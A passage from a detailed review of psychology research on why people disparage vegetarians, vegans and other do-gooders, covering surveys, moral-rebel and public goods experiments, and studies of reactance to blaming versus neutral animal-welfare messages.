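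MacInnis and Hodson also surveyed 371 people who didn't eat meat, nearly two-thirds of them vegans. Among the vegans, 24.5% said a friend had reduced contact after learning of their diet, compared with 3.8% of the vegetarians. Nine percent of the vegans and none of the vegetarians believed they had lost a job because of their diet. Nobody reported losing a home or a bank loan for that reason.

These figures probably overstate how often this happens. MacInnis and Hodson recruited partly through online vegetarian and vegan groups, where people with bad experiences may be more likely to respond. People also can't be sure why a friend drifted away. Two-thirds of the vegans were counted as experiencing "at least some" everyday discrimination, but that category included anyone whose average answer was at least "less than once a year".

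### Admiration mixed with dislike

Minson and Monin described their results as a "puzzling ambivalence" more than outright hostility, and later researchers studied that mixture. *Moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans* (Dolan, 2021) describes an experiment by Ben De Groeve, Liselot Hudders and Brent Bleys with 412 British omnivores. Each participant answered questions about one randomly assigned group: omnivores, flexitarians (people who try to eat less meat), vegetarians or vegans. About 100 people judged each group, and nobody rated vegans side by side with their own group.

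Participants were most willing to associate with omnivores, then flexitarians, then vegetarians, and were slightly unwilling to associate with vegans. They rated vegetarians and vegans as more moral than omnivores, but also as more eccentric and, above all, more moralistic, meaning self-righteous and narrow-minded. Seeing them as eccentric and moralistic predicted less willingness to associate with them. In their own words, participants called vegetarians and vegans "considerate" and "eco-friendly" but also "judgmental" and "preachy".

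Omnivores can therefore believe that vegans are better people and still not want them around. This is hard to explain if they just think vegans are mistaken. Participants also saw flexitarians as moral, but didn't find them especially moralistic. The theory of anticipated reproach predicts this result, because someone who still eats some meat can hardly condemn everyone who eats meat. But flexitarians are also less unusual than vegans and easier to cook for, and participants thought they lacked commitment.

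De Groeve told Dolan that it is unclear whether the moralistic stereotype is accurate. Some omnivores may have met preachy vegans, and others may only imagine being judged. He also pointed out that many people want to avoid harming animals but eat them anyway, which psychologists call the meat paradox. If he is right, Minson and Monin were too quick to assume that meat-eaters have no existing unease that a vegetarian could trigger.

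Several other findings fit this mixture of admiration and disparagement. In preliminary data that Minson and Monin cite, people rated vegetarians higher than meat-eaters on goodness but lower on strength. In a short survey of the focus groups in *If I Didn′t Do Sports, I Would Definitely Eat Less Meat* (2025), omnivores gave people on a fully plant-based diet their lowest marks on "weak/strong" and "pale/rosy". The survey was mainly a way to start a discussion, so it shows only that the image of weakness persists. That image resembles the defence that Monin called trivialization. *Moralistic stereotyping of vegans* (De Groeve, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes people who admire vegans' aims and commitment but find them arrogant and overcommitted.

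MacInnis and Hodson instead interpret the ambivalence as envy. Their participants rated vegans higher on competence (3.59 out of 5) than on warmth (3.20), a pattern that some psychologists associate with envious prejudice. The difference for vegetarians was only 0.14 points. All four ratings were above the middle of the scale, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they felt envious, so the data are not enough to establish envy.

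### What if someone calls slaughter "murder"?

The surveys asked about vegetarians and vegans as groups. In *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, Leach and Dhont (2023) tested how people react to one person's choice of words, using three studies with 1,409 UK adults. "Non-speciesist" language here means wording that avoids treating animals as less important because of their species. Examples were "murder" and "flesh" instead of "go through" and "meat", "non-human animals reared for food" instead of "food animals", and "she" and "someone" instead of "it" and "something".

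In the first study, 250 people read a made-up social media exchange about a local farm. When a man in the exchange used all three forms, readers were much more likely to think he was vegetarian or vegan (*d* = 0.94), although he never mentioned his diet. The second study tested each form separately and analysed responses from 343 meat-eaters. They were less willing to meet, befriend or work with a speaker who used "murder" and "flesh" (*d* = −0.56). Using "someone" and "she" made almost no difference (*d* = 0.01), and "non-human animals reared for food" had a small effect that was not statistically significant (*d* = −0.20).

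Calling a cow "someone" did not, by itself, put meat-eaters off or make them think the speaker was vegetarian. If anything, they thought the speaker was slightly less likely to be vegetarian. The word implies that an animal matters, but apparently too subtly for readers to take it as a stand. "Murder" is an accusation, and people who buy meat can easily tell that it is aimed at them.

In the third study, participants expected to meet John and first read his account of a day at a farm, which used either all three forms of non-speciesist language or none. The 485 meat-eaters were much less keen to meet him if he used it, averaging 3.05 instead of 4.28 on a seven-point scale (*d* = −0.97). They also found him far more arrogant (4.28 against 1.77, *d* ≈ 1.8) and, surprisingly given his concern for animals, slightly less compassionate.

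Leach and Dhont also recruited 300 people who didn't eat meat, and this comparison comes closest to the one between participants and observers in the moral rebel experiments. Vegans were keener to meet John when he used the language (*d* = 0.67). Vegetarians who ate eggs or dairy were less keen (*d* = −0.69), much like the meat-eaters. Strict vegetarians, who consume no animal products but don't consider themselves fully vegan, showed no preference, though there were only 46 of them.

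This is roughly what anticipated reproach predicts, since John's condemnation might also cover people who drink milk. But vegans share his beliefs, and people usually like others who agree with them, which could explain the same result. The arrogance ratings are harder for the theory to explain. Participants who ate no meat also found John more arrogant when he used the language (3.59 against 1.97, a *d* of about 1.1), and this was true of vegans too. They had little reason to defend their own conduct from his criticism, so much of the impression must come from how the words sound.

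Leach and Dhont never asked participants what they thought John would think of them. Their measure of arrogance included "judgemental" and "preachy", but these items rate John's character and are only indirect evidence that participants expected reproach. Arrogance statistically explained more of the meat-eaters' reluctance to meet him than compassion did, but as with the earlier tests of mediation, this doesn't prove that it caused the reluctance. The large effects in the third study also came from language that included an accusation of murder, whereas Minson and Monin's students reacted to vegetarians who hadn't said anything.

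### How do people react to a quiet request?

In *The impact of explaining vegetarian meal requests on the affective responses*, Laffan and Howard (2024) asked a representative sample of British meat-eaters to imagine someone requesting a vegetarian meal at a pub, a restaurant, a dinner party or a barbecue. The person gave no explanation, mentioned being vegetarian or cutting down on meat, or gave a reason.

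Contrary to Laffan and Howard's prediction, saying "I'm vegetarian" when asking for a vegetarian meal did not significantly worsen how people saw the person, compared with giving no explanation. Giving an environmental reason made the person seem preachier but also more moral. Everyone being judged had asked for a vegetarian meal, so the experiment can't show how people see vegetarians compared with people who order meat. It does suggest that the label alone adds little to what the request already conveys.

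Participants judged the person more harshly when they were hosting the meal than when they were eating out, for example as more judgmental and less moral. Turning down a host's own cooking may seem like more direct criticism, but it also makes more work for the host, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Most hosts said they would happily provide a vegetarian option (82% at a barbecue and 77% at a dinner party), and fewer than 3% said they would refuse.

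## Is the dislike caused by felt judgement or by something else?

A guest who asks for a vegetarian meal departs from what everyone else is doing, shows that she belongs to a different group and may imply that the others are doing wrong. Any of these could make people dislike her. The evidence suggests that the moral implication is one cause, because people are cooler towards someone who gives a moral reason, especially if they don't meet that moral standard themselves. It is much less clear whether they mind what she thinks of them or what she makes them think of themselves.

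The dislike could have four explanations other than anticipated moral reproach. People may dislike anyone who breaks a social norm, or they may be competing with the do-gooder for a good reputation. They may be defending their group and its way of life. Or they may have noticed that some vegetarians and vegans do look down on them.

### The same refusal for different reasons

Norm-breaking is the simplest of these explanations. People who eat together expect to share food, and someone who opts out is harder to predict and makes the meal harder to plan. This would explain why MacInnis and Hodson's participants gave such low ratings to people who avoid gluten by choice. It also predicts that a person's reason for breaking the norm won't affect how much others dislike her.

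Cramwinckel, van Dijk and colleagues (2013) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The threat of moral refusers for one's self-concept*. Participants tasted a sausage and then learned that another participant, invented by the researchers, had refused to taste it. The refuser gave either a moral reason (animal welfare) or a non-moral one (disliking the taste). Participants disliked the moral refuser more. Encountering the moral refuser also lowered their opinion of themselves and produced cardiovascular responses that the researchers interpreted as a sign of threat.

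Both refusers turned down the same food, so norm-breaking can't explain why participants disliked one more than the other. Cramwinckel and colleagues found that participants who had washed their hands before the encounter showed neither the lower self-evaluations nor the extra dislike, and that washing helped most among people with a strong moral identity. Washing doesn't change anything about the refuser, so if the result holds up, the dislike depends partly on how secure people feel about themselves. The effect is surprising, though, and needs an independent replication before researchers rely on it heavily.

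In *The social dynamics of morality*, a dissertation that includes the sausage research, Cramwinckel (2016) concluded that labelling or seeing an act as moral strongly affects how people react, whatever the act is. Laffan and Howard's experiment on meal requests, with 1,117 participants, supports this using a different pair of reasons. It compared health and environmental reasons with no reason.

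An environmental reason made the person seem preachier, whereas a health reason made the person seem less preachy, judgmental and self-righteous than no reason did. The advantage of a health reason over silence suggests that meat-eaters who hear no reason partly suspect a moral one. But a health reason may also work as an excuse, since people forgive an inconvenience more easily if it seems necessary. The sausage experiments are less open to this explanation, because disliking the taste is a poor excuse.

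Laffan and Howard's study found effects on participants' impressions more than on what they said they would do. Neither reason changed how likely participants were to invite the person again, and 79% said they were somewhat or very likely to.

The motive seems to matter less when the vegan is campaigning. In the first of two experiments by De Groeve and colleagues, 390 omnivores judged a vegan advocate motivated by either animal ethics or health. They saw the ethical advocate as more moral than the health advocate, but not as more arrogant or overcommitted. In the second experiment, with 1,177 omnivores, ethical vegans seemed more arrogant than health vegans, and vegans who advocated seemed more arrogant than those who didn't.

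Someone who promotes veganism for health accuses nobody of wrongdoing. If that person seems as arrogant as an animal advocate, then telling people what to eat must itself provoke dislike, which is closer to psychological reactance than to anticipated reproach. But health isn't a perfectly neutral comparison, because some people moralize it too.

Ethical vegans seemed more morally committed than health vegans, but advocacy also narrowed that gap. A likely reason is that it made observers suspicious of their motives. In *No good deed goes unpunished*, Raihani and Power (2021) review several studies in which people who advertised their good deeds seemed less generous, and argue that observers look for selfish motives when help appears self-promoting. Such suspicion is a further reason to dislike do-gooders that doesn't involve feeling judged by them, and it resembles the first defence Monin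 (2007) described.

### The same reason, with and without a stake in it

Someone who favours the norm explanation could reply that the norm may be against bringing up animal welfare while other people are eating, rather than about food itself. Giving a moral reason would then break the norm, and the experiments on motives would show only that people dislike moralizing. But then everyone who hears the moral reason should mind it, whether or not their own conduct is in question.

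The experiment in *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* allows a test. The researchers told participants about grocery shops that sell food without packaging. They asked half the participants whether they would sign and share an online petition for more such shops, and deliberately made this sound like a chore. Most (84%) said no. The other half received no request. Everyone then read a Facebook post by Tim, a fictitious student who had signed the petition and invited others to sign. He gave either environmental reasons, ending with "let's go green!", or financial ones, ending with "let's not waste our money!"

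Participants rated Tim on a seven-point scale, where higher is better, and then reported how satisfied they were with themselves.

| | Tim signed for the environment | Tim signed to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of Tim by people who had declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| Rating of Tim by people with no chance to sign | 5.65 | 4.98 |
| Self-satisfaction of people who had declined | 4.92 | 5.55 |
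| Self-satisfaction of people with no chance to sign | 5.86 | 5.61 |

People who had declined to sign preferred the Tim who wanted to save money (*d* = 0.59), while people who had never had the chance to sign preferred the environmentalist (*d* = 0.76). Both groups read the same moralizing post, so a general dislike of moralizing can't explain why their preferences differed. The reversal is clearer than in the experiments on moral rebels because both preferences were statistically significant and the sample of 214 was larger than in any of the 2008 studies.

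People who had declined also varied much more in their ratings of the environmentalist (standard deviation 1.52) than in their ratings of the Tim who wanted to save money (0.54). Some must have disliked the environmentalist a good deal and others must have liked him, since his average was above the midpoint even in this group. The average drop of 0.67 points therefore combines very different reactions.

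The researchers left out 19 people who had agreed to sign, all of them from the group that received the request. These people probably sympathized with the cause, so removing them could have lowered that group's average rating of the environmentalist. But their removal can't explain the whole result. About 50 people who had declined to sign rated the environmentalist. If half of the excluded people had also rated him, and each had given him a perfect 7, his average would have risen only to about 4.8, well below the 5.65 he received from people with no chance to sign.

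Because Tim was only a name on a screen, the researchers argue that he must have affected participants by reminding them of their own moral shortcomings, rather than by making them fear his disapproval. *Efforts to overcome vegetarian induced dissonance among meat eaters* (Rothgerber, 2014) treats the meat paradox as an inner conflict of this kind. An omnivore with this conflict could feel uncomfortable around a vegetarian without thinking about her opinion of him.

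The guilt and shame that Laffan and Howard's participants reported after hearing environmental reasons fit this account well. But Tim's absence doesn't rule out anticipated reproach, since Minson and Monin's students had definite expectations of how vegetarians would rate them even with no particular vegetarian present. The petition experiment also has the same weakness as the mediation test in the 2008 research. It measured self-satisfaction after participants had rated Tim, so they may have felt worse about themselves because they had just been unkind about someone well-meaning.

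A better way to separate reproach from the contrast with the do-gooder's conduct is to have her say that the choice works for her and that others should make their own. The researchers suggest that this would make her less threatening. It would remove most of the reproach but leave the contrast, so if people disliked her just as much, the contrast would be the more likely cause. However, the disclaimer also takes away pressure, so a drop in dislike wouldn't show whether reproach or reactance was responsible.

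### Doubts about the burglary task

The 2008 experiments on moral rebels left open two explanations for the dislike that involve no moral threat. Participants who had accused Jones may have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter, or they may have stuck to their first impression of the line-up as an innocent puzzle.

O'Connor and Monin tested both explanations in 2016 and concluded that neither accounts for the rejection. This matters most for the first-impressions explanation, which had been the more troublesome because it also predicts that people who did the task and people who only watched will disagree about the rebel.

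O'Connor and Monin's second study separated the rebel's principled stance from the act of rebelling. At work, for example, one employee might tell her colleagues that a report is misleading but sign it anyway, while another might refuse to sign and give no reason. They found that both the stance and the act seem to contribute to the dislike. They also concluded that people imagine a moral person would reject them and then reject that person in return.

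People therefore dislike rebels somewhat even apart from the principle behind the rebellion. This is the best experimental evidence that norm-breaking explains part of the dislike, although refusing to do what others have done can also suggest an unspoken judgment.

### Why groups punish their most generous members

Economists and psychologists study generosity with the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 40. If one player contributes everything and the others nothing, the doubled pot holds 40 coins and each player receives 10, so the contributor finishes with 10 and the other three with 30. In many versions, players can then pay to have someone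 else fined.

In public goods games, most fines go to players who contribute little. But Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran these games in a range of cultures and found that some players also paid to fine the most generous, a practice called antisocial punishment. Its frequency varied widely between societies. Parks and Stone (2010) let players vote on whom to expel, and groups expelled their most generous members as often as their worst free-riders, even though the generous members made the group richer.

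Raihani and Power quote explanations from players that point to reputation. "No one else is doing what he does. He makes us all look bad," one wrote. Another complained, "Next to Person Blue I look like a bad guy." A good reputation is partly relative, so one person's generosity can lower everyone else's standing even if it does them no other harm. Fining or expelling the generous player removes the comparison.

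None of this requires the other players to expect moral reproach. A contribution in these games is just a number, so the generous player doesn't have to mention a principle or criticize anyone. He could think well of the others, and they would still look worse beside him. They care about how they rank and who can see the ranking, so competition for reputation should be fiercest when someone is about to choose between the players.

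According to Raihani and Power, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) found that antisocial punishment was most common when others were assessing the players as possible partners for a later game that depended on trust. People who only watch a public goods game have no standing in it to protect, and they rarely punish generous players.

The behaviour of such outsiders also counts against the norm explanation. In *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* (2014), outsiders could pay a fixed price to punish any or all of the players. They aimed almost all their punishment at people who failed to contribute, even in groups where failing to contribute was normal. If people punished behaviour for being unusual, these outsiders would have punished the rare contributors in those groups. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reached a similar conclusion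 using a two-person game in which players could punish their own partners.

Yet norms must matter at least somewhat inside the group. Many who voted to expel generous players described the generosity as unusual, and "no one else is doing what he does" is a complaint about breaking a norm as much as about reputation.

Players may also have more ordinary motives, such as revenge or wanting to win. Some may fine a generous player because they guess that he fined them earlier. In *Justine Effect* (2014), Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues made such revenge harder by mixing their 118 players into new groups after every round, and they still reported punishment of the most self-sacrificing players. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (2015) argues that players who want to come first at any cost will fine others to get ahead, whether or not they think anyone has behaved unfairly.

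### Stickers and comparison in children

Tasimi, Dominguez and Wynn (2015), in *Do-gooder derogation in children*, used no money or fines. They gave six stickers to each of 64 children aged eight to ten and told them about Jeff and Sam, two other children who had also received six stickers each. One had given five stickers to Gary, who had none, and the other had given him one. The children then chose whether they wanted Jeff or Sam as a friend.

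Of the 32 children who only heard the story, 30 chose the generous boy. The researchers asked the other 32 whether they wanted to give Gary any stickers themselves before they chose. Two gave at least as many as the generous boy. Of the 30 who gave fewer, 22 chose him and 8 (27%) preferred the stingy boy, compared with 6% of the children who only heard the story. This difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 64 new children and made the generous and stingy characters adults, as we would expect if people mainly compare themselves with others like them.

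Tasimi and colleagues point out that children most often gave three stickers, so the boy who gave five and the boy who gave one were equally far from the norm. A child who disliked any departure from the norm should have had no favourite, but most children preferred the generous boy even after he had given more than they had.

The result is fragile, because the *p*-value would have been about .08 instead of .04 if one of the eight children who chose the stingy boy had chosen the generous one. But its direction matches the games with adults, and the generous boy expressed no principle and criticized nobody. Looking worse than someone may be enough to make that person less appealing, at least to a few people. The experiment asked only for a choice between the two boys, so the children may instead have liked the stingy boy more because he made them look good.

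Do-gooder derogation doesn't require competition for reputation. Minson and Monin's students filled in questionnaires, with no partner to compete for and nobody to outshine, and they still rated vegetarians more harshly after thinking about how vegetarians would rate them. O'Connor and Monin also concluded that the urge to look good doesn't explain the rejection of moral rebels. But people at a real dinner party do have an audience, so studies that rely on private questionnaires probably miss some of the derogation that such competition causes.

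### Defending a way of life

Reproach and reputation don't explain very well why omnivores call vegetarians weak, pale or hippies. If the complaint is that vegetarians feel superior, "arrogant" should be enough. An explanation based on identity fits these insults better. De Groeve, Bleys and Hudders (2022) argue in their review, *Ideological resistance to veg\*n advocacy*, that a vegetarian or vegan advocate threatens both the omnivore's moral self-image and his identity as someone who eats animal products, along with the belief system that makes eating them seem normal, natural, necessary and nice.

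On this account, omnivores defend themselves by arguing that meat does little harm or that nobody can avoid eating it, and by not finding out how farms work. Most of the insulting stereotypes about vegans support one of these defences. If vegans are oversensitive, the harm can't be so bad. If they are sickly, people must need meat, and if they are cranks, nobody has to listen to them.

Levine and Marques describe a theory of deviance within groups in which members reject people who oppose the group's typical position. They may welcome someone who takes that position to an extreme, because he makes the group more distinct from its rivals. Omnivores should then like someone who defends meat more strongly than they do, whereas the norm explanation predicts that they would find him strange too.

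Some of Laffan and Howard's results fit the identity explanation better than the guilt explanation. Participants who were more attached to meat thought worse of the person who asked for a vegetarian meal on all nine traits, including "judgmental", "boring" and "stupid". They also felt more hostile and irritable than other participants, but less guilty and ashamed. If guilt caused the hostility, the most hostile people should have felt the most guilt.

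These participants may have defended themselves so well that no guilt remained, but then almost any amount of guilt would fit the theory. The simpler interpretation is that people who love meat resent a challenge to it, much as football fans resent someone who calls the sport stupid. The researchers didn't assign anyone to love meat, so other differences between the participants may also contribute.

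De Groeve and colleagues acknowledge that omnivores generally don't see their diet as central to who they are or take pride in it, which is a difficulty for their identity-threat account. They reply that the identity comes to mind when an advocate challenges it. They also treat Minson and Monin's measure of anticipated moral reproach as an indirect measure of identity threat. It may well be one, but a measure of both felt judgement and identity threat can't help show which of them causes the dislike.

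Experiments without established groups are more informative. People who shop with their own jars weren't a familiar rival group to anyone in the petition experiment, and children who give away one sticker don't have an ideology. The effects appeared anyway, so they can't require a threat to a group. Such a threat may still strengthen them where groups do exist. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* (2024) notes that people may suspect moral critics from another group of wanting to show off their superiority. In that case, an omnivore who sees vegans as a rival group will also expect more reproach from them.

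### Do vegetarians and vegans look down on omnivores?

De Groeve and colleagues conclude from earlier surveys that the stereotype of vegetarians and vegans as moralistic is partly true, since they may generally look down on omnivores more than omnivores look down on them. Many vegetarians and vegans regard eating animals as immoral and disgusting. Some vegans also judge vegetarians, whom they see as hypocrites for eating eggs and dairy.

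But omnivores probably exaggerate how harsh these judgments are, as the meat-eaters in Minson and Monin's follow-up survey did. People can also think an act is wrong without thinking that someone who does it is a worse person. A vegan who ate meat until last year may think eating it is seriously wrong and still feel little contempt for people who eat it now.

The disapproval omnivores usually see is even milder. Many vegetarians and vegans are reluctant to discuss their diet, and some occasionally eat meat to avoid conflict. Laffan and Howard cite a laboratory experiment by Bolderdijk and Cornelissen in which vegetarians and vegans worried about how others would see them, and being able to give a personal reason instead of a moral one didn't reduce the worry. The typical vegetarian may therefore disapprove more than she shows, but less than omnivores imagine.

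People can be right to expect a judgment and still react defensively to it, so accurate perception of disapproval and anticipated reproach are not fully competing explanations. They differ over why people respond with dislike. If the omnivore is only perceiving the vegan accurately, then boosting his opinion of himself, through self-affirmation or hand-washing, should not change how unpleasant he finds her. People whose own conduct isn't in question should also find her just as unpleasant.

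The evidence slightly favours defensiveness on both points. The findings on self-affirmation and hand-washing come from small or unreplicated studies. People with nothing at stake did prefer the environmentalist Tim to the Tim who wanted to save money, but he wasn't rude to anyone in either version. Even vegans found Leach and Dhont's John more arrogant when he called slaughter murder. Some advocates do sound arrogant, and that is enough to explain why people dislike them.

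### Where the explanations work together

Breaking a norm is the weakest of these as a general explanation. It can't explain the effect of motives, and outsiders don't punish people just for being unusual. It probably adds a little dislike in every case, as the gluten ratings and the penalty for rebelling without a principle suggest.

The best-supported claim is that a moral act irritates people more when it reflects badly on their own conduct. The sausage and petition experiments and the studies of moral rebels all point to this. The evidence that expected reproach causes the irritation is thinner, consisting mainly of Minson and Monin's second study and mediation tests that can't establish causation. Expected reproach probably adds to the irritation, but so does simply feeling inferior or guilty, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

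The other explanations mostly account for who reacts strongly and in which situations. Attachment to meat and loyalty to a way of life help explain why some omnivores bristle at a request that most would happily accommodate. Competition for reputation matters when other people are watching and comparing. An advocate's actual manner matters most when she says something harsh.

At work, several of these causes can occur together. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) distinguish whistleblowing, which exposes clear wrongdoing to people who didn't know about it, from moral objection, which is a complaint about something less clearly wrong, made to colleagues who are often complicit in it. The objector goes against the group, makes the others look bad to anyone watching and gives each of them a reason to wonder whether they should have spoken up too. Colleagues who dislike her for objecting may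 not know which of these bothers them.

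## When do moralizing messages provoke reactance, and what reduces it?

Many people feel pushed when they are told what they must do, and they tend to get annoyed and argue back. The evidence for this is good but comes mostly from health messages, and the reaction seems to make those messages only a little less persuasive. Fewer experiments have tested moral messages, and their results are less consistent. They suggest that advocates do slightly better if they present facts about suffering without blaming the audience.

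### How do researchers measure reactance?

Brehm believed nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. As Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, this meant researchers could attribute a message's failure to reactance without any evidence that the audience had felt it.

In 2005, the communication researchers Dillard and Shen published a way to measure reactance that many later studies have adopted. In their model, as researchers now use it, a person first sees a message as a threat to their freedom. This makes them angry and leads them to think of objections, which psychologists call counter-arguing. The anger and objections then lower their agreement with the message. For example, an omnivore who reads "You must stop eating meat" might think the leaflet is trying to decide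 for him, feel irritated, and object that his grandfather ate bacon every day and lived to 95. He might then be less willing to cut down on meat than if the leaflet had been gentler.

Researchers measure each step with its own questions. For perceived threat, people rate how much they agree with four statements, including "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "The message tried to make a decision for me." *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists all four. For anger, people rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. For counter-arguing, they write down what they were thinking as they read. Research assistants split these answers into single thoughts, remove those that express feelings or have nothing to do with the message, and count the negative ones. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard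 and colleagues, 2025), a study of climate appeals, counted "I do not let anyone tell me how to travel" as a critical thought.

This coding is slow, so many researchers ask people to rate their own thoughts instead. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (Richards, Curcio and Hall, 2025) used statements such as "The thoughts I had about this message were negative." Reynolds-Tylus noted in 2019 that nobody had systematically checked whether such ratings work as well as coding.

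Dillard and Shen also tested how anger and counter-arguing are related, in one experiment on flossing and another on student drinking. Reactance could be only counter-arguing, only anger, two reactions with separate effects, or a single state that appears as both. The single-state model fit best in both experiments, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. Rains and Turner (2007) added a fifth possibility, in which people get angry first and then look for objections, but the single-state model still fit better. Rains (2013) reached the same conclusion in a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people.

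### Can the measure tell pressure from insult?

A message can make readers angry and critical for reasons unrelated to their freedom, such as Reynolds-Tylus's examples of grammatical errors and a badly chosen font. Researchers are therefore supposed to check that people felt their freedom was threatened before calling their anger reactance.

This matters even more for moral messages, because those that push people often insult them too. Kim, Levine and Allen found that personal insults and poor arguments produce the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts as threats to freedom. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* repeated their experiment on another topic with a similar result. So an omnivore who gets angry at a leaflet and argues with it may feel pushed, looked down on or given bad reasons, and his scores for anger and counter-arguing would look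 much the same in each case.

The standard measure of reactance therefore can't distinguish reactance from anticipated moral reproach. The questions about perceived threat are more specific, but someone who feels guilty might also agree that a message "tried to pressure me". Richards and colleagues mention a proposal to treat the mixture of anger and negative thoughts as general resistance to persuasion, and to call it reactance only when a threat to freedom causes it.

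An early thesis on sun exposure, *Antecedents of reactance to a UV exposure intervention* (2005), tried to separate criticism of people's past behaviour from threats to their freedom as causes of reactance. It found mild support for both, but less for criticism. The thesis recommended making the criticism more noticeable in future studies, so the weaker result may only mean that participants barely noticed it.

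People also resist messages for reasons other than pressure or insult. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists reluctance to change and concern about deception alongside threats to freedom. An omnivore may argue with a film about farming because he likes his current diet, or because he suspects the film-makers picked the worst farm they could find.

### How much persuasion does forceful language cost?

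*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Language that threatened people's freedom raised reactance compared with milder language (*r* = .20, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.4). Persuasion was negatively correlated with both anger (*r* = −.23) and negative thoughts (*r* = −.18). Reactance did not differ significantly between messages that described the gains from acting and messages that described the losses from not acting.

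Bünzli and colleagues quote somewhat stronger links from an earlier meta-analysis, apparently the one by Rains. The links were .37 between perceived threat and reactance, and −.30 between reactance and persuasion.

We can roughly estimate how much forceful language reduces persuasion through reactance by multiplying two effects. If the effect of forceful language on reactance is .20 and the effect of reactance on persuasion is −.20 to −.30, the product is −.04 to −.06. This is a drop in persuasion of about 0.1 standard deviations, half of what researchers usually call a small effect.

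Even this may be too high, because experimenters vary the wording of a message but not how angry people get. Someone who already disagrees with a message is likely to be annoyed by it and unpersuaded, which would produce a negative correlation even if the annoyance had no effect on persuasion.

Another meta-analysis, by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard, covered 35 studies of personal health messages with 10,658 participants. According to Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, the meta-analysis supported each step of the model but found only a weak link between reactance and persuasion, and results varied widely between studies. The researchers also classified the features that made messages forceful, such as "must", exclamation marks, sweeping claims and telling people they have no choice. Messages with more of these features did not provoke stronger reactions.

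Ma and colleagues left out messages about helping others, such as appeals for organ donation, because people may respond to them for different reasons. This makes their results hard to apply to moral advocacy. A doctor who tells someone to drink less is trying to help the drinker, while an animal advocate asks people to give something up for the sake of others. People might tolerate more pressure when it is meant to protect others, as they tolerate laws against assault, or they might tolerate less because the request implies that they have been doing harm.

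Under Brehm's theory, a strong moral claim could produce either no reactance or a lot of it, depending on whether it convinces. The theory holds that people react only to threats to freedoms they believe they have, and people who make moral arguments often dispute that the freedom exists. For example, a vegan who says that animals have a right to life is saying that nobody is entitled to kill them for food. An omnivore who accepts this no longer believes he has a freedom to defend. If he rejects it, the argument threatens that freedom more completely than a health warning would.

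### The same facts with and without blame

The most direct evidence on moral messages comes from *The cost of attributing moral blame* (Shulman, Shnitzer-Akuka and Reifen-Tagar, 2021), which reports three experiments in Israel. Omnivores read flyers about the suffering of farm animals that differed only in their title and opening sentences.

The blaming flyer, "Eating meat is a violent act," began by stating that meat-eaters knowingly support the industry. The absolving flyer, "What does the meat industry have to hide?", explained that farms keep their barns out of public view to protect their profits. Shulman and colleagues expected the blaming flyer to threaten readers' moral self-image, making them more defensive and less willing to change.

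Study 1 supported this, based on responses from 301 omnivores recruited through social media. On scales from 1 to 10, those who read the blaming flyer supported vegetarianism and veganism less (4.16 versus 5.00, *d* = 0.36) and were less willing to take steps such as trying a meatless Monday (3.77 versus 4.65, *d* = 0.38). They also believed more strongly in human superiority over animals (*d* = 0.26) and were less inclined to see veganism as a moral question (*d* = 0.32). But they did not agree more that eating meat is natural, necessary, normal and nice.

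Both groups did about equally well on a seven-question memory test about the flyer, averaging 5.41 and 5.57. The blamed readers had therefore paid attention to the same facts about cows and chickens, but drew a less favourable conclusion from them.

Study 2 was more than twice as large, with 689 omnivores from a paid survey panel, and found no significant differences. It added a third flyer with a neutral opening, titled "Consumption of meat in Israel: the facts". It also included a manipulation check, a question to test whether participants noticed what the experimenters had varied. They apparently hadn't, because they didn't rate the blaming flyer as significantly more blaming than the absolving one.

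Study 2 may have failed to test the theory, since people who don't feel blamed have nothing to defend against. But Study 1 had no manipulation check, so nobody knows whether its participants felt blamed either. If Study 2's broad sample of adults couldn't tell a blaming opening from an absolving one, advocates who agonize over the difference in real campaigns may be wasting their time.

Shulman and colleagues pointed out that participants in Study 2 were older, more conservative and more often male than those in Study 1, and may have been less open to changing their diet. Their analysis gives this explanation little support, because the flyers' effect didn't depend significantly on age, gender or politics. Paid participants may also have read the opening less carefully.

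Before Study 3, the researchers tested a better set of questions on 133 people, mostly students, who did rate the blaming flyer as more blaming, with averages of 4.70 and 3.98 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.51). For Study 3, the researchers again recruited through social media and on a college campus, and 316 omnivores each read one of the three flyers.

| Study 3, average ratings | Blaming | Neutral | Absolving | Blaming against absolving (*d*) |
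|---|---|---|---|---|
| How blaming the flyer seemed | 4.33 | 4.01 | 3.96 | 0.22 |
| Reactance | 3.04 | 2.88 | 2.54 | 0.29 |
| Denying that veganism is a moral question | 5.95 | 5.32 | 5.08 | 0.28 |
| Belief in one's ability to change diet | 4.38 | 4.72 | 4.91 | 0.36 |
| Support for vegetarianism and veganism | 4.56 | 5.03 | 5.22 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to change | 3.87 | 4.45 | 4.67 | 0.34 |

The differences between the blaming and absolving flyers were all in the predicted direction, and all but the first were significant. But Shulman and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference in only one direction and so halve the *p*-value. They committed to this before collecting the data, so they didn't choose the tests to suit the results. With the more usual two-tailed tests, the difference in willingness to change would still be significant (*p* of about .02), the difference in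 reactance would be barely significant (*p* just under .05), and the difference in support would not be significant (*p* of about .06).

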